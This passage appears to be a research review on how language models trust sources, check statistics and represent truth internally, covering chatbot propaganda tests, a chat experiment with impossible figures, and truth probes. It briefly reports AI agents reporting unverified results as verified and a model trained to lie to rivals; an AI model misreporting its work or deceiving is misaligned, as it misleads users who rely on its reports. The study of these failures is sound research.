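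Tests of public chatbots are more realistic but lose most of this control. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online. NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story they wrote a neutral question and a leading one, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026 they asked six chatbots with web access all 30 questions.

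On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunk, an answer had to correct the claim at the start, assess the claim or its sources accurately, and reach the right conclusion. The chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots, but Google's still debunked most of the stories, and only Microsoft Bing's failed more often than not. Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links.

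The result is good news about these products and stories, and it shows that chatbots don't repeat everything they find online. But NPR and NewsGuard did not vary the appearance of the stories, so the test can't show whether the chatbots resisted a credible appearance or had some other reason to reject the claims. One likely reason is that other pages contradicted them. NewsGuard had written fact-checks of all 15 stories, whereas nobody had published a correction of bixonimania for months. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools are wrong more often when there are many doubtful sources and few reliable ones.

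The same limit applies to the finding that Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones. Those sources may have misled Claude, or the stories it got wrong may have had less reliable coverage. Like the study of hospital notes and Reddit posts, this one included no true items for comparison.

*As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer, which counts as failing to debunk even though it doesn't endorse the claim. Declining is a serious shortcoming for a user who wants the facts, but it isn't evidence that the chatbots believed the claims.

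### What to hold fixed

A tester who wants to attribute a choice to one influence needs to change that influence and keep the rest of the prompt the same:

| Influence | What to change | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How directly the passage addresses the question | The evidence, style, length and source |
| Style | Tone, wording or layout | The facts, length and source, and how directly the passage addresses the question |
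| Named source | The name or the track record | Every other word of the passage |
| Agreement | The number of independent observations | How often the same text appears |

The question has to stay the same too, and it should be about the claim, not the source. The tester also needs to present the passages in both orders and include a version that names no sources.

Testers can use invented facts to measure a model's preference between sources, because the model can't already know them, but not to find out whether that preference causes errors. That requires questions with settled answers and the same crossed design as for single claims, with the more credible source right in half the items. If that source were always right, a model that trusted the source's name would look the same as one that checked the claim.

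## Testing whether a model applies the checks it can perform

When Zhang and colleagues put two sources' track records in the prompt, all six models could nearly always identify the better record, but only one made full use of that information when choosing an answer. Models may likewise find the flaw in a false claim when asked to review it, but rely on the claim in ordinary work. A tester can check for this by giving the model the same claim twice, first alone with a request to check it, then as part of a task where checking would help but nobody asks for it.

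Rohan Pradhan and Steve Goley, of Amazon, ran more than a million trials of this kind for *Trust, but Don't Verify*. They conclude that models can detect fabricated statistics but don't use that ability when combining several sources. Their data support this much better for some models and kinds of flaw than for others.

### Four sources in a workplace chat

In each trial, the model reads a workplace chat in which four sources estimate the same number, and a colleague then asks the model for its best estimate. In one version, an investment team wants to know what percentage of customers stay with a company called Aurex. The sources are a senior partner, a bank's research report, an executive at one of Aurex's customers, and the team's analyst. A second version asks for an advertising campaign's sales per dollar spent, and a third asks for the percentage of people in a county who have an infection.

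Only the analyst's message changes in form. In the customer retention version, it always gives the same estimate, such as 75%, with one of six kinds of support:

| Presentation | What the analyst says about the estimate |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | It came from a model of customer losses |
| Method alone | 18 months of sales records, 2,400 accounts, a correction for comparing several customer segments |
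| Method with valid figures | The same method, with a 95% interval of 72–78% |
| Method with impossible figures | The same method, with a 95% interval of 74.97–75.03% and p = 0.0000001 |
| Out-of-place jargon alone | Real statistical terms that don't suit the task, such as a "heteroskedasticity adjustment" |
| Out-of-place jargon with a figure | The same jargon, with R² = 0.89 |

In the advertising and infection versions, the valid and impossible messages differ in only one number. In the retention version, the impossible message also adds a p-value, which makes it look more rigorous and may offset some of the credibility it loses because of the interval.

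Pradhan and Goley also varied which sources agreed, whether sources had conflicts of interest, and how senior the partner or other authority sounded. This made 2,304 combinations for each subject, with 20 trials of each. The six models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two open-weight 32-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and OLMo 3.1 Think.

### Why the figures are impossible

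A 95% confidence interval allows for the error that comes from observing only a sample. When a share p comes from n customers, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 75% of 2,400 customers, that is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) = 0.0088,

or 0.88 percentage points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 73.3% to 76.7%, so it is about 3.5 points wide. The analyst's interval is 0.06 points wide, or 58 times too narrow. Because the width shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, an interval that narrow would take about 8 million customers. (If the 2,400 accounts were all of Aurex's customers, retention would be a simple count with no sampling error, but then the analyst would have no reason to give an interval.)

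The flaw in the advertising message is harder to see. The campaign ran as an experiment across 14 regions, and the analyst reports a p-value of 0.00003. A permutation test can't produce a p-value that low here. It compares the result with what every other way of dividing the regions would have given, and there are at most 3,432 ways to divide them, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. But the message doesn't say that the analyst used a permutation test, and other tests can produce smaller p-values, so a model that doesn't object may have reasonably assumed that the analyst used one of those.

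In the infection message, the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 from a model that combines wastewater samples with clinical data. Both kinds of data are noisy, which limits how closely they can agree. Pradhan and Goley put the limit at about 0.75 and the highest published value at about 0.87. A correlation of 0.97 is therefore very implausible, though this case is less clear-cut than that of the interval.

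### Measuring how far a model follows the analyst

The Source Preference Index measures where the model's estimate falls between the analyst's figure and the average of the others:

SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's, and c is the mean of the other sources' estimates. An index of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it followed the analyst. Suppose the analyst estimates 75% and the other sources estimate 45%, 48% and 45%, an average of 46%. If the model estimates 65%, the index is (65 − 46) / (75 − 46) = 0.66.

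When other sources agree with the analyst, c moves closer to a and the index becomes harder to interpret. The main results therefore come from trials in which the analyst disagrees with everyone else. In these trials, adding a method and valid figures to the bare claim raised the index by 0.445 on average. Disclosing conflicts of interest changed it by 0.018 across all trials, and stressing the authority's seniority made no difference.

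### Reviews of the claim alone

For the isolated test, Pradhan and Goley told each model that it was a statistical reviewer and asked it to look for problems in the analyst's message. Every model criticised every message, including all the valid ones. Counting objections would therefore show nothing, so a judge model counted only reviews that named the specific flaw:

| Model | Retention interval (%) | Advertising p-value (%) | Infection correlation (%) |
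|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 15 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 7 | 97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 0 | 84 |
| Qwen3 32B | 95 | 1 | 93 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 97 | 0 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 23 | 20 |

The judge seems reliable, because one of the researchers independently labelled 100 reviews and agreed with it on 95. In the other five, the judge had been too strict. But nobody measured the rate of false alarms, meaning how often a model called the valid interval of 72–78% too narrow or the valid correlation of 0.71 too high. This hardly matters for the retention interval, because Opus calculated the correct interval and compared it with the reported one. It matters more for the infection correlation, because a reviewer who finds fault with everything can easily complain that a result looks too good.

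### The same claim in the chat

In the chat, impossible figures helped the analyst almost as much as valid ones. Across all subjects and models, they raised the index by about 74% as much. If valid figures raised it from 0.40 to 0.56, for example, impossible ones would raise it to about 0.52. A careful reader would give impossible figures no credit, and Pradhan and Goley use the same standard, saying that impossible statistics should count no more than no statistics at all.

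Out-of-place jargon had little more effect on the estimates than a bare claim. It affected most of these models less than the meaningless equation affected many of Eriksson's participants. OLMo was a partial exception. When asked which source was most credible, it chose the analyst 78% of the time if the message had jargon with a figure, compared with 9% for a bare claim.

The 74% is an average over three subjects that gave very different results. A second measure shows this. It takes how far the model's estimate moves when one source switches from its high value to its low one, as a share of the movement from all four sources. Equal weighting would give the analyst 25%. Averaged over the six models and all patterns of agreement, the analyst's share was:

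| Subject | Method alone (%) | With valid figures (%) | With impossible figures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 42 | 60 | 47 |
| Advertising | 64 | 77 | 79 |
| Infection | 65 | 74 | 79 |

In the retention task, where the flaw is easiest to find, the impossible figures lost most of their benefit. Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gave them practically no credit. Opus gave the analyst 60% of the influence with the method alone, 60% with the impossible interval and 72% with valid figures. The corresponding shares were 44%, 44% and 66% for Sonnet, and 45%, 46% and 62% for GPT-5.4. By Pradhan and Goley's standard, these three models treated the impossible interval correctly. Haiku, Qwen and OLMo found the flaw in at least 95% of isolated reviews but still gave the impossible interval more than half the extra weight they gave a valid one.

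The advertising results are weak evidence about unused ability, because the models rarely found that flaw in isolation either. The infection results are the best evidence of it. Opus named the flaw in 96% of reviews, but the analyst's share in the chat rose from 75% with the valid correlation to 84% with the implausible one. Sonnet's rose from 84% to 88%. Both models apparently took the higher correlation as a sign of a better analysis.

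Pradhan and Goley also asked the models to name the most or least credible source without giving an estimate, in case the precise numbers had anchored their answers. With impossible figures, the six models named the analyst as most credible 76–100% of the time. The results again varied by subject. In the retention task, Opus chose the analyst as most credible 98% of the time with valid figures and 52% with impossible ones. It never named the analyst as least trustworthy with valid figures, but did so in 31% of trials with impossible ones.

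### What the models wrote while reasoning

Some models pointed out the flaw in the analyst's estimate in their written reasoning but followed the analyst anyway. In one retention trial, the analyst estimated 49% and the others' estimates averaged about 82%. Sonnet called the analyst's confidence interval suspicious, wrote "Something seems off", and settled on about 52–55%, an index between 0.82 and 0.91. In another trial, Opus called the analyst's estimate the most rigorous "despite the suspiciously tight confidence interval" and adopted it exactly.

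These cases are not typical. In the retention task, a judge model found that Opus questioned the impossible figures in 15% of its reasoning traces, Sonnet in 29% and Haiku in 24%. In those traces, they still endorsed the analyst 65%, 48% and 77% of the time, respectively. Only about 10–18% of all traces therefore contained both a doubt and an endorsement, and most contained no doubt. In the other two subjects, the three models questioned the figures in at most about 6% of traces. The judge agreed only moderately with a person about what counted as questioning (kappa 0.46).

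It is not always an error for a model to endorse a source after raising a doubt about it. The other sources in the retention chat give no method, and one of them is relaying a conversation. A reader could decide that the analyst had mistyped the interval or misused some software, and still prefer an estimate from 2,400 accounts to a partner's impression. The model makes an error if it trusts the analyst more because of the interval. A single trace can't show whether it did, because the trace doesn't show how the model would have judged the analyst's method without the interval.

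### Warnings and a checklist

If models can find these flaws, an instruction to look for them might be enough. Pradhan and Goley added three instructions of increasing precision to the prompt, again with the analyst as the only dissenter. The last was a checklist that named the exact checks needed, such as whether an interval's width fits the sample size, and told the model to give less weight to sources that failed. This is an unrealistic amount of help, since a real user wouldn't know in advance which flaw to expect. For Opus 4.5, the index changed as follows:

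| Added instruction | Impossible figures | Valid figures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Think carefully and evaluate all sources | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Verify that each source's statistics are consistent | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Checklist | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

The general warning did not help. The checklist cut Opus's reliance on impossible figures by more than half, but it also lowered reliance on valid ones by 0.18. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 also relied somewhat less on valid figures. Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces "blanket skepticism rather than selective discernment".

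This is too pessimistic, because Opus treated valid and impossible figures alike without the checklist and clearly preferred the valid ones with it. In signal detection terms, it became both more discerning and more reluctant to trust. In all six models, the checklist widened the gap between reliance on valid figures and reliance on impossible ones, from 0–0.10 to 0.11–0.28. GPT-5.4 came closest to the ideal, as its reliance fell by 0.22 on impossible figures and by only 0.04 on valid ones. The results for the open models were stranger. The checklist raised Qwen's reliance on impossible figures by 0.12 and on valid ones by 0.24, perhaps because it drew attention to the only source with any statistics to check.

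### Signals inside two models

Pradhan and Goley also looked for internal signals of the quality of the method and of the numbers in the two open models, by training probes on activations at the end of the prompt. Each probe takes the average activation for messages with a property, subtracts the average for messages without it, and scores new messages along the resulting direction. They trained each probe on one subject and tested it on another, so it couldn't succeed by recognising one subject's vocabulary.

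The probe for telling suitable methods from out-of-place jargon carried over well, with an AUC of 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. The probe for telling valid numbers from impossible ones was near chance, at 0.52 and 0.56. But when the models read only the analyst's message, the number probes separated valid from impossible numbers with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88. Pradhan and Goley infer that the models have a signal for valid numbers and that the multi-source task suppresses it.

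Their scoring makes this inference doubtful. For the isolated messages, they scored a completely reversed ranking as a perfect one. For example, a number probe trained on the infection task and tested on retention ranked every impossible figure on the wrong side of every valid one. Its AUC was 0, but they scored it as 1. Without that adjustment, the averages are about 0.40 in Qwen and 0.46 in OLMo, slightly worse than guessing. In a separate check on jargon density, they reject this kind of adjusted score as a measure of transfer.

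A more modest interpretation fits the data better. When the model reads the numbers on their own, each kind of flaw leaves a clear trace in it, but the traces differ and may reflect only unusual strings of digits. Some of this information survives in the chat. In OLMo, a probe trained and tested only on the retention task separated the impossible interval from the valid one with an AUC of 0.995. The models seem to lack a general ability to recognize that a set of numbers can't be right, and the isolated test doesn't show that they ever had it.

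To test whether the presentation of the claim influences the estimate, Pradhan and Goley scrambled the model's representation of the analyst's method and statistics with random noise, then restored the original one layer at a time and measured how much of the original estimate came back. Restoring these words brought back much of the estimate when the analyst was alone, but had almost no effect when most other sources agreed with the analyst. The layer-by-layer results were nearly identical for valid and impossible figures. The experiment covered all three subjects on Qwen but only retention on OLMo. It skipped the written reasoning, so it describes only the model's first reading of the chat. However, reasoning hardly changed the behaviour in the four models where it could be switched off, which gave nearly the same weight to impossible and valid figures with or without it.

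OLMo's developers have released versions from several stages of its post-training, so one can test when the weakness arises. Valid figures raised the index only 0.02 more than impossible ones after training on example answers, and 0.06 more after the last round of training with checkable rewards. Over the same stages, the advantage of a suitable method over jargon grew from 0.44 to 0.61. Rewards for correct final answers evidently taught the model more about which methods suit a problem than about whether the numbers it receives are possible. The problems used in this kind of training usually contain correct figures, so checking them would earn the model no extra reward.

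### Whether the chat or the request makes the difference

In the chat, unlike in the isolated review, the claim appears among other sources and the model must give an estimate instead of a review. Either difference could explain why it misses the flaw there. To separate them, a tester would also ask for an estimate from the claim alone and for a review of the claim within the chat. The instruction to verify each source's statistics is close to the second test, and its effect on Opus suggests that much of the gap comes from what the model is asked to do.

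In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) kept the material the same and changed only the request. He wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans, each with a lung nodule and a more urgent finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked to report everything significant, four models almost always mentioned the urgent finding. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned it in 8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%. A narrow request can therefore lead a model to omit a finding it can identify, even when no sources conflict. An omission is weaker evidence than misplaced trust, though, because a model that writes only about the nodule has done what the user asked.

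Models show a similar gap on mathematics problems. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) put errors into 1,200 problems. One problem, for example, says that 10% of a library's books are German in one sentence and 20% in another. OpenAI's o4-mini pointed out the error in 4.0% of cases when only asked to solve the problem and in 74.2% when told to check for errors. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 28.2% to 73.2%. But the team tested the checking instruction only on flawed problems, so some of the gain may come from models reporting more errors whether or not a problem contains one.

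Newer models do better without a warning and seldom raise false alarms. *RPCBench* (2026) tests 11 models on requests for recommendations, some of which contain a flawed assumption. On 400 matched pairs, the models objected to 49.5% of the flawed requests and only 0.55% of the sound ones. If we treat an objection as a "yes", these rates give a d′ of about 2.5 and a c of about 1.3. The models could tell the two kinds of request apart quite well but were very reluctant to object. The review prompt in the statistics experiment had the opposite effect and led models to object to everything.

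A model that accepts a false premise may also be following the user's lead on purpose. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, describes a passage that doesn't say how many settlements the Normans controlled. Asked for the number, a model answers that the passage doesn't give it. Asked for the total population "given that" there were 12 settlements of 400 people, it answers 4,800. Four models with 2 to 26 billion parameters objected 8–30 percentage points less often when they could use the unsupported fact in a calculation. Madiraju acknowledges that "given that" can simply mean "suppose", in which case 4,800 is the right answer. This defence applies less to the analyst's interval, because the colleague in the chat asks for the true retention rate.

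### Agents and reviewers

No one seems to have directly replicated the chat experiment yet, but studies have found the same pattern in AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines failed runs. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the agent's mistake before the mistake's effects appeared. The agents acted on the evidence in 7 runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. All these runs failed, so the figures don't measure how often agents make good use of such evidence in successful runs.

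Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested 17 fast systems that pick an agent's next action from a list, along with a reasoning model. They asked each system factual questions about the same situation. Most wrong actions came from systems that had answered the factual questions correctly. Where those facts settled the right action, a simple program that combined the system's own answers corrected the error. In those cases the systems had failed to put the facts together, which may also be part of the problem in the chat, where a model must connect the interval's width with the sample size several words earlier.

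A model asked for a review doesn't always check as well as it can. In *BadScientist* (2025), AI reviewers often accepted fabricated research papers, sometimes after flagging problems with their integrity. Explicit integrity checks occasionally raised acceptance, and the reviewers detected fabrication barely better than chance. A fabricated paper may contain nothing as easy to check as a flawed interval, which takes one line of arithmetic. Because a model's ability to check is limited, a tester has to measure it for each kind of flaw before concluding that the model failed to use it.

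### Newer models

All three Claude models in the chat experiment and GPT-5.4 now have successors, and some later models behave differently. Shin tested three flagship models on 24 of his scan descriptions. Claude Opus 4.8 reported the urgent finding in at least 83% of cases despite a narrow request, and in 96% when the prompt forbade it to mention anything else. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it in at most 9% of cases under a narrow request. GPT-5 never did, although it had only 9 usable pairs of answers for the ordinary version of that request. A second model can also perform the missing check. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reread each description alongside GPT-4o mini's narrow report, it caught every omission but raised false alerts on 3 of 24 descriptions with no urgent finding.

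Models have also become more likely to reject nonsense questions. Arena, a site that compares AI models, describes BullshitBench as a set of questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. Three judge models grade whether each answer identifies the question as nonsense. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before late 2025, models from every company accepted such questions at least half the time. Claude Sonnet and then Claude Opus began to reject them more than 70% of the time, well ahead of GPT and Gemini.

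Judging by their dates, those are probably the same 4.5 versions that gave extra weight to an implausible correlation in the infection task. Rejecting a senseless question is more like rejecting out-of-place jargon, which those versions already did well, than checking whether a number is possible. So a high score on BullshitBench can't replace rerunning the chat experiment on a current model.

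## Looking inside the model for a signal of truth

When a model relies on a false claim, its answer often doesn't show whether it missed the error or detected it but didn't use that information. If the developer has published the model's parameters, a researcher can record the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer and check whether they differ between true and false claims. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier like the ones Pradhan and Goley trained for sound methods and valid numbers. A truth probe can make the same mistake as the model, because it too may learn a feature that only tends to go with truth.

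### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in each. To make a truth probe, a researcher runs a few hundred true and false statements through the model and records the activations at one layer, usually for the last token, since by then the model has processed the whole statement. The simplest kind, which Pradhan and Goley used, subtracts one average from another:

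d = average activations for true statements − average activations for false statements

The result, d, is a direction in the space of activations. To score a new statement, the probe multiplies each of the statement's activations by the matching number in d and adds up the products. A higher score means the probe rates the statement as more likely to be true. Another common method, logistic regression, adjusts the numbers in d until the probe classifies the training statements as well as it can. With either method, the researcher then tests the probe on statements that were not used to train it.

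A control shows that the signal comes from the model's training and not from the probe. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. Every probe had an AUC of 1 with Llama-3.1-8B's trained parameters, but the AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.58 when the parameters were random.

That control can't show what the signal is. Take the invented corpus again, in which 400 of the 600 true claims are formal but only 100 of the 400 false ones are. Suppose a model had just two activations, one that is 1 for true claims and −1 for false ones, and one that is 3 for formal claims and −3 for informal ones. The averages are (1, 1) for true claims and (−1, −1.5) for false ones, so d is (2, 2.5), and the scores are:

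| Claim | Truth activation | Style activation | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, formal | 1 | 3 | 9.5 |
| False, formal | −1 | 3 | 5.5 |
| True, informal | 1 | −3 | −5.5 |
| False, informal | −1 | −3 | −9.5 |

This probe has a high AUC of 0.92 on new claims from the same corpus, but it scores every false formal claim above every true informal one. On a test set of only those two kinds of claim, its AUC would be 0, even though the model has a perfect signal of truth. So a high AUC doesn't prove that a probe reads truth, and the model may have a signal of truth even when a probe's AUC is low.

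Logistic regression would do better on this example, because truth alone separates the claims perfectly. No method helps if truth and another feature always coincide in the training data, a problem that Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls perfect aliasing. He trained Gemma-2-9B to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be reading either. On conversations with rivals its AUC for the true bit was 0.006, almost perfectly reversed. One might have concluded that the model had learned to hide the truth, but a probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1. (The second probe also had about twice as many examples, and since the prompt states the bit, it may have been reading a stored copy of the prompt.)

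### The truth direction

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) is the main source of the idea that one direction separates true statements from false ones across many subjects. Others had already trained truth probes, but some of those failed on statements containing the word "not". Marks and Tegmark used very simple statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and tested each probe on subjects it had not been trained on. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers were over 95% accurate on translations of Spanish words.

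A probe might separate true statements from false ones by detecting how probable the text is, since true statements are often more likely. For plain statements about which country a city is in, truth and probability had a correlation of 0.85. For negated statements about cities, the correlation was −0.63. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model's most likely country is France, which makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark also trained a probe to tell likely text from unlikely text. It did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements were improbable, so probability can't fully explain the success of the truth probes.

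They then tested whether the model uses the direction. They showed it a statement about a Spanish word, asked for the label TRUE or FALSE, and added the probe's direction to the activations for false statements. If D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the effect is

(D for altered false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

Suppose D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and the alteration moves the false ones to 0.3. The effect is 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75. An effect of 1 would mean that the model treats false statements just like true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction found by subtracting averages, using city statements and their negations, had an effect of 0.85. Logistic regression on the same statements gave a direction with an effect of only 0.33, although the two probes were about equally accurate. A probe's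 accuracy is evidently a poor guide to whether the model uses the direction the probe finds.

However, the direction that separated likely from unlikely text had an effect of 0.70, although its training data had no truth labels. This may be because truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 on the Spanish words. Changing a model's answers is therefore not enough to show that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that with simple, uncontroversial statements they can't separate truth from what is commonly believed, which is the distinction that matters most for false claims that look true.

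### Unfamiliar wording

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, October 2025) is the most direct challenge to the idea of a stable signal of truth. The researchers used ten models and four datasets: simple true-or-false statements, MMLU, TruthfulQA, and OpenBookQA, whose questions often need some reasoning. They altered the statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, translating them into French and Spanish, or using the word order of Yoda from Star Wars ("Much to learn, you still have").

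Haller and colleagues then trained new probes on each altered set. A probe trained on clean text might fail on misspelt text only because the signal had moved to another direction, where a new probe could find it. If the new probe also fails, the activations have changed in a way that makes truth harder to detect.

To measure how unfamiliar the wording was, they used perplexity, which is based on the probability p that the model gives to each of a text's N tokens:

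perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

If a three-token text has probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens each time. If a typo lowers the last probability to 0.001, the perplexity rises to 20. For OLMo, a model with public training data, Haller and colleagues compared perplexity with how often the text's six-token sequences occurred in that data. The correlation was −0.69, so versions of the statements with rarer sequences tended to have higher perplexity.

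On the unaltered true-or-false statements, Llama 3.1 8B's two activation probes and P(True), which reads the model's answer instead, all had AUCs of at least 0.96. All three fell as perplexity rose. For the non-linear probe, a small neural network, the slopes were:

| Dataset | Slope of AUC against perplexity |
|---|---|
| MMLU | −1.76 |
| OpenBookQA | −0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.47 |
| True-or-false statements | −0.43 |

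These slopes are hard to interpret in absolute terms. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but a slope standardised within a single dataset can't be lower than −1, so they probably standardised across several. In another analysis, the slope for the same model and kind of probe was −0.53 on MMLU and −0.67 on the questions the model had answered correctly, so the signal was no more robust when the model answered correctly.

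Perplexity doesn't fully explain the changes in AUC. Translation lowered AUC substantially without raising perplexity, while negation changed neither perplexity nor the AUC of the activation probes. Subjects with more familiar wording weren't always more robust, either. Questions on American history started with low perplexity but lost a lot of AUC, while those on electrical engineering started with higher perplexity and lost less.

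### Does the result show that truth depends on appearance?

Haller and colleagues conclude that models rely on "superficial resemblance to their training data" to determine truth. Their experiment shows that truth becomes harder to read from the activations when the wording is strange, but not that a credible appearance makes a false claim register as true. They altered true and false statements in the same way, so appearance never favoured either. Formal prose with a citation is also familiar text, which if anything should have low perplexity, unlike the strange wording they tested.

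The loss may instead come from difficulty in reading. With a stray punctuation mark every five characters, a model may no longer recognise the name of a city, and so can't tell what the statement claims. The fall in P(True) fits this explanation, since a model that can't read a statement can't answer questions about it. The steeper fall on MMLU also fits, since its statements combine a question with an answer and there is more to misread. The results on correctly answered questions don't rule this out, because the model had answered them in their original wording. One could test this explanation by training a probe on the same garbled sentences for something unrelated to truth, such as whether they are about animals or cities. If that probe lost as much accuracy, the problem would be reading in general.

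The choice of layer may also have exaggerated the loss. For each dataset, Haller and colleagues picked the layer that worked best on the original statements and used the same layer for the altered ones. If a model needs more layers to make sense of a garbled sentence, they would have counted a signal that appeared in a later layer as lost.

### More capable models and later layers

Other work suggests that the signal becomes more consistent as models improve. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about six subjects and tested them on negated versions. The probes failed on all six for Llama-2-7B, worked on four for Llama-3.1-8B, and worked on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But the researchers counted any AUC above 0.5 as success, so a probe that guessed at random would pass about half the time.

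In the experiments by Haller and colleagues, by contrast, the 70-billion-parameter Llama had the least robust activations of the models tested. The two findings are compatible because Bao and colleagues tested whether one direction works for two kinds of clean sentence, while Haller and colleagues tested whether any signal remains in damaged sentences. A large model could have a single direction for truth in ordinary prose and still lose it when the text is full of errors.

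The comparison also shows that reusing an old probe can give a different result from training a new one. For Llama 3.1 8B, a new probe could detect the truth of negated statements as well as plain ones, but an old probe often couldn't, because the information was in a different direction from the one it used.

Part of the reason is that the signal develops from layer to layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe on plain statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on other plain statements. But in layers 4 to 10 their AUC on negated statements was close to 0, as we would expect if they detected whether a city and a country belong together and so scored "Paris is not in France" as true. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.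 Bao and colleagues probed the 8-billion-parameter model at about layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two signals about equally strong, so a later layer might have given better results.

### Claims that are neither true nor false to the model

A probe with only two categories, true and false, has no category for a claim that the model knows nothing about. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested 16 models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some statements used invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Even when allowed to abstain if uncertain, ordinary two-way probes often confidently classified these statements as true or false. The researchers conclude that such probes rely on proxies that only partly reflect truth. A probe could likewise confidently classify a claim about bixonimania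 as true or false.

Their alternative has three parts: one separates true statements from everything else, one does the same for false statements, and one for statements that are neither. It reads every token instead of only the last, and it transferred better to new subjects than the two-way probes did. Its directions for truth and falsehood were not exact opposites, which is further evidence against a single scale from false to true.

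The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the two-way probes had no "neither" statements in their training data. A simpler three-way probe that read only the last token also did much better than the two-way probes, so adding the third category produced much of the gain. Every "neither" statement contained made-up words, so the three-way probes may partly be detecting strange names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call for tests with more natural examples. A real disease missing from the model's training data would be a fairer test than an invented one.

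In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found several directions even among claims with definite answers. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one kind of truth, such as scientific facts, worked well on others, such as facts about fictional worlds. But these probes were barely better than chance (AUC about 0.55) when the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the kinds worked on all of them. So when a probe fails to transfer, the model may still have a general signal that the training examples were too narrow to find.

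### When only the style changes

Typos are a poor substitute for a change of register, which Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested directly. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set based on American medical licensing exams, and paired each with a right and a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in the style of a textbook, a patient, a clinical note and a casual internet post. The team trained probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions, using four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and tested them on all four versions of the other 100. They also tried the probes on new medical specialties and two other exams:

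| Change from the training data | Average fall in AUC |
|---|---|
| New specialty | 0.03 |
| New style | 0.095 |
| New exam (medical questions from MMLU) | 0.12 |
| New exam (MedMCQA, from India) | 0.21 |

Mishra and colleagues call the signal largely robust to style, which is fair compared with the loss on MedMCQA, where the probes were close to guessing. But the average AUC on textbook style was only 0.775, so the fall of 0.095 removes about a third of the probes' advantage over chance. The shift in style was large, since the casual posts and clinical notes had six to seven times the perplexity of the original questions. The probes lost more AUC on styles with higher perplexity, in line with Haller and colleagues, though the signal did not collapse.

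Several checks support the result. Probes trained on shuffled labels had an average AUC of 0.49, so the probes trained on the real labels had learned something about correctness. When Gemini did the rewriting instead of Claude, the average fall was 0.079. On 84 questions written by real patients, the probes had AUCs of 0.70 and 0.68 for the two larger models, but only 0.61 and 0.54 for the smaller ones.

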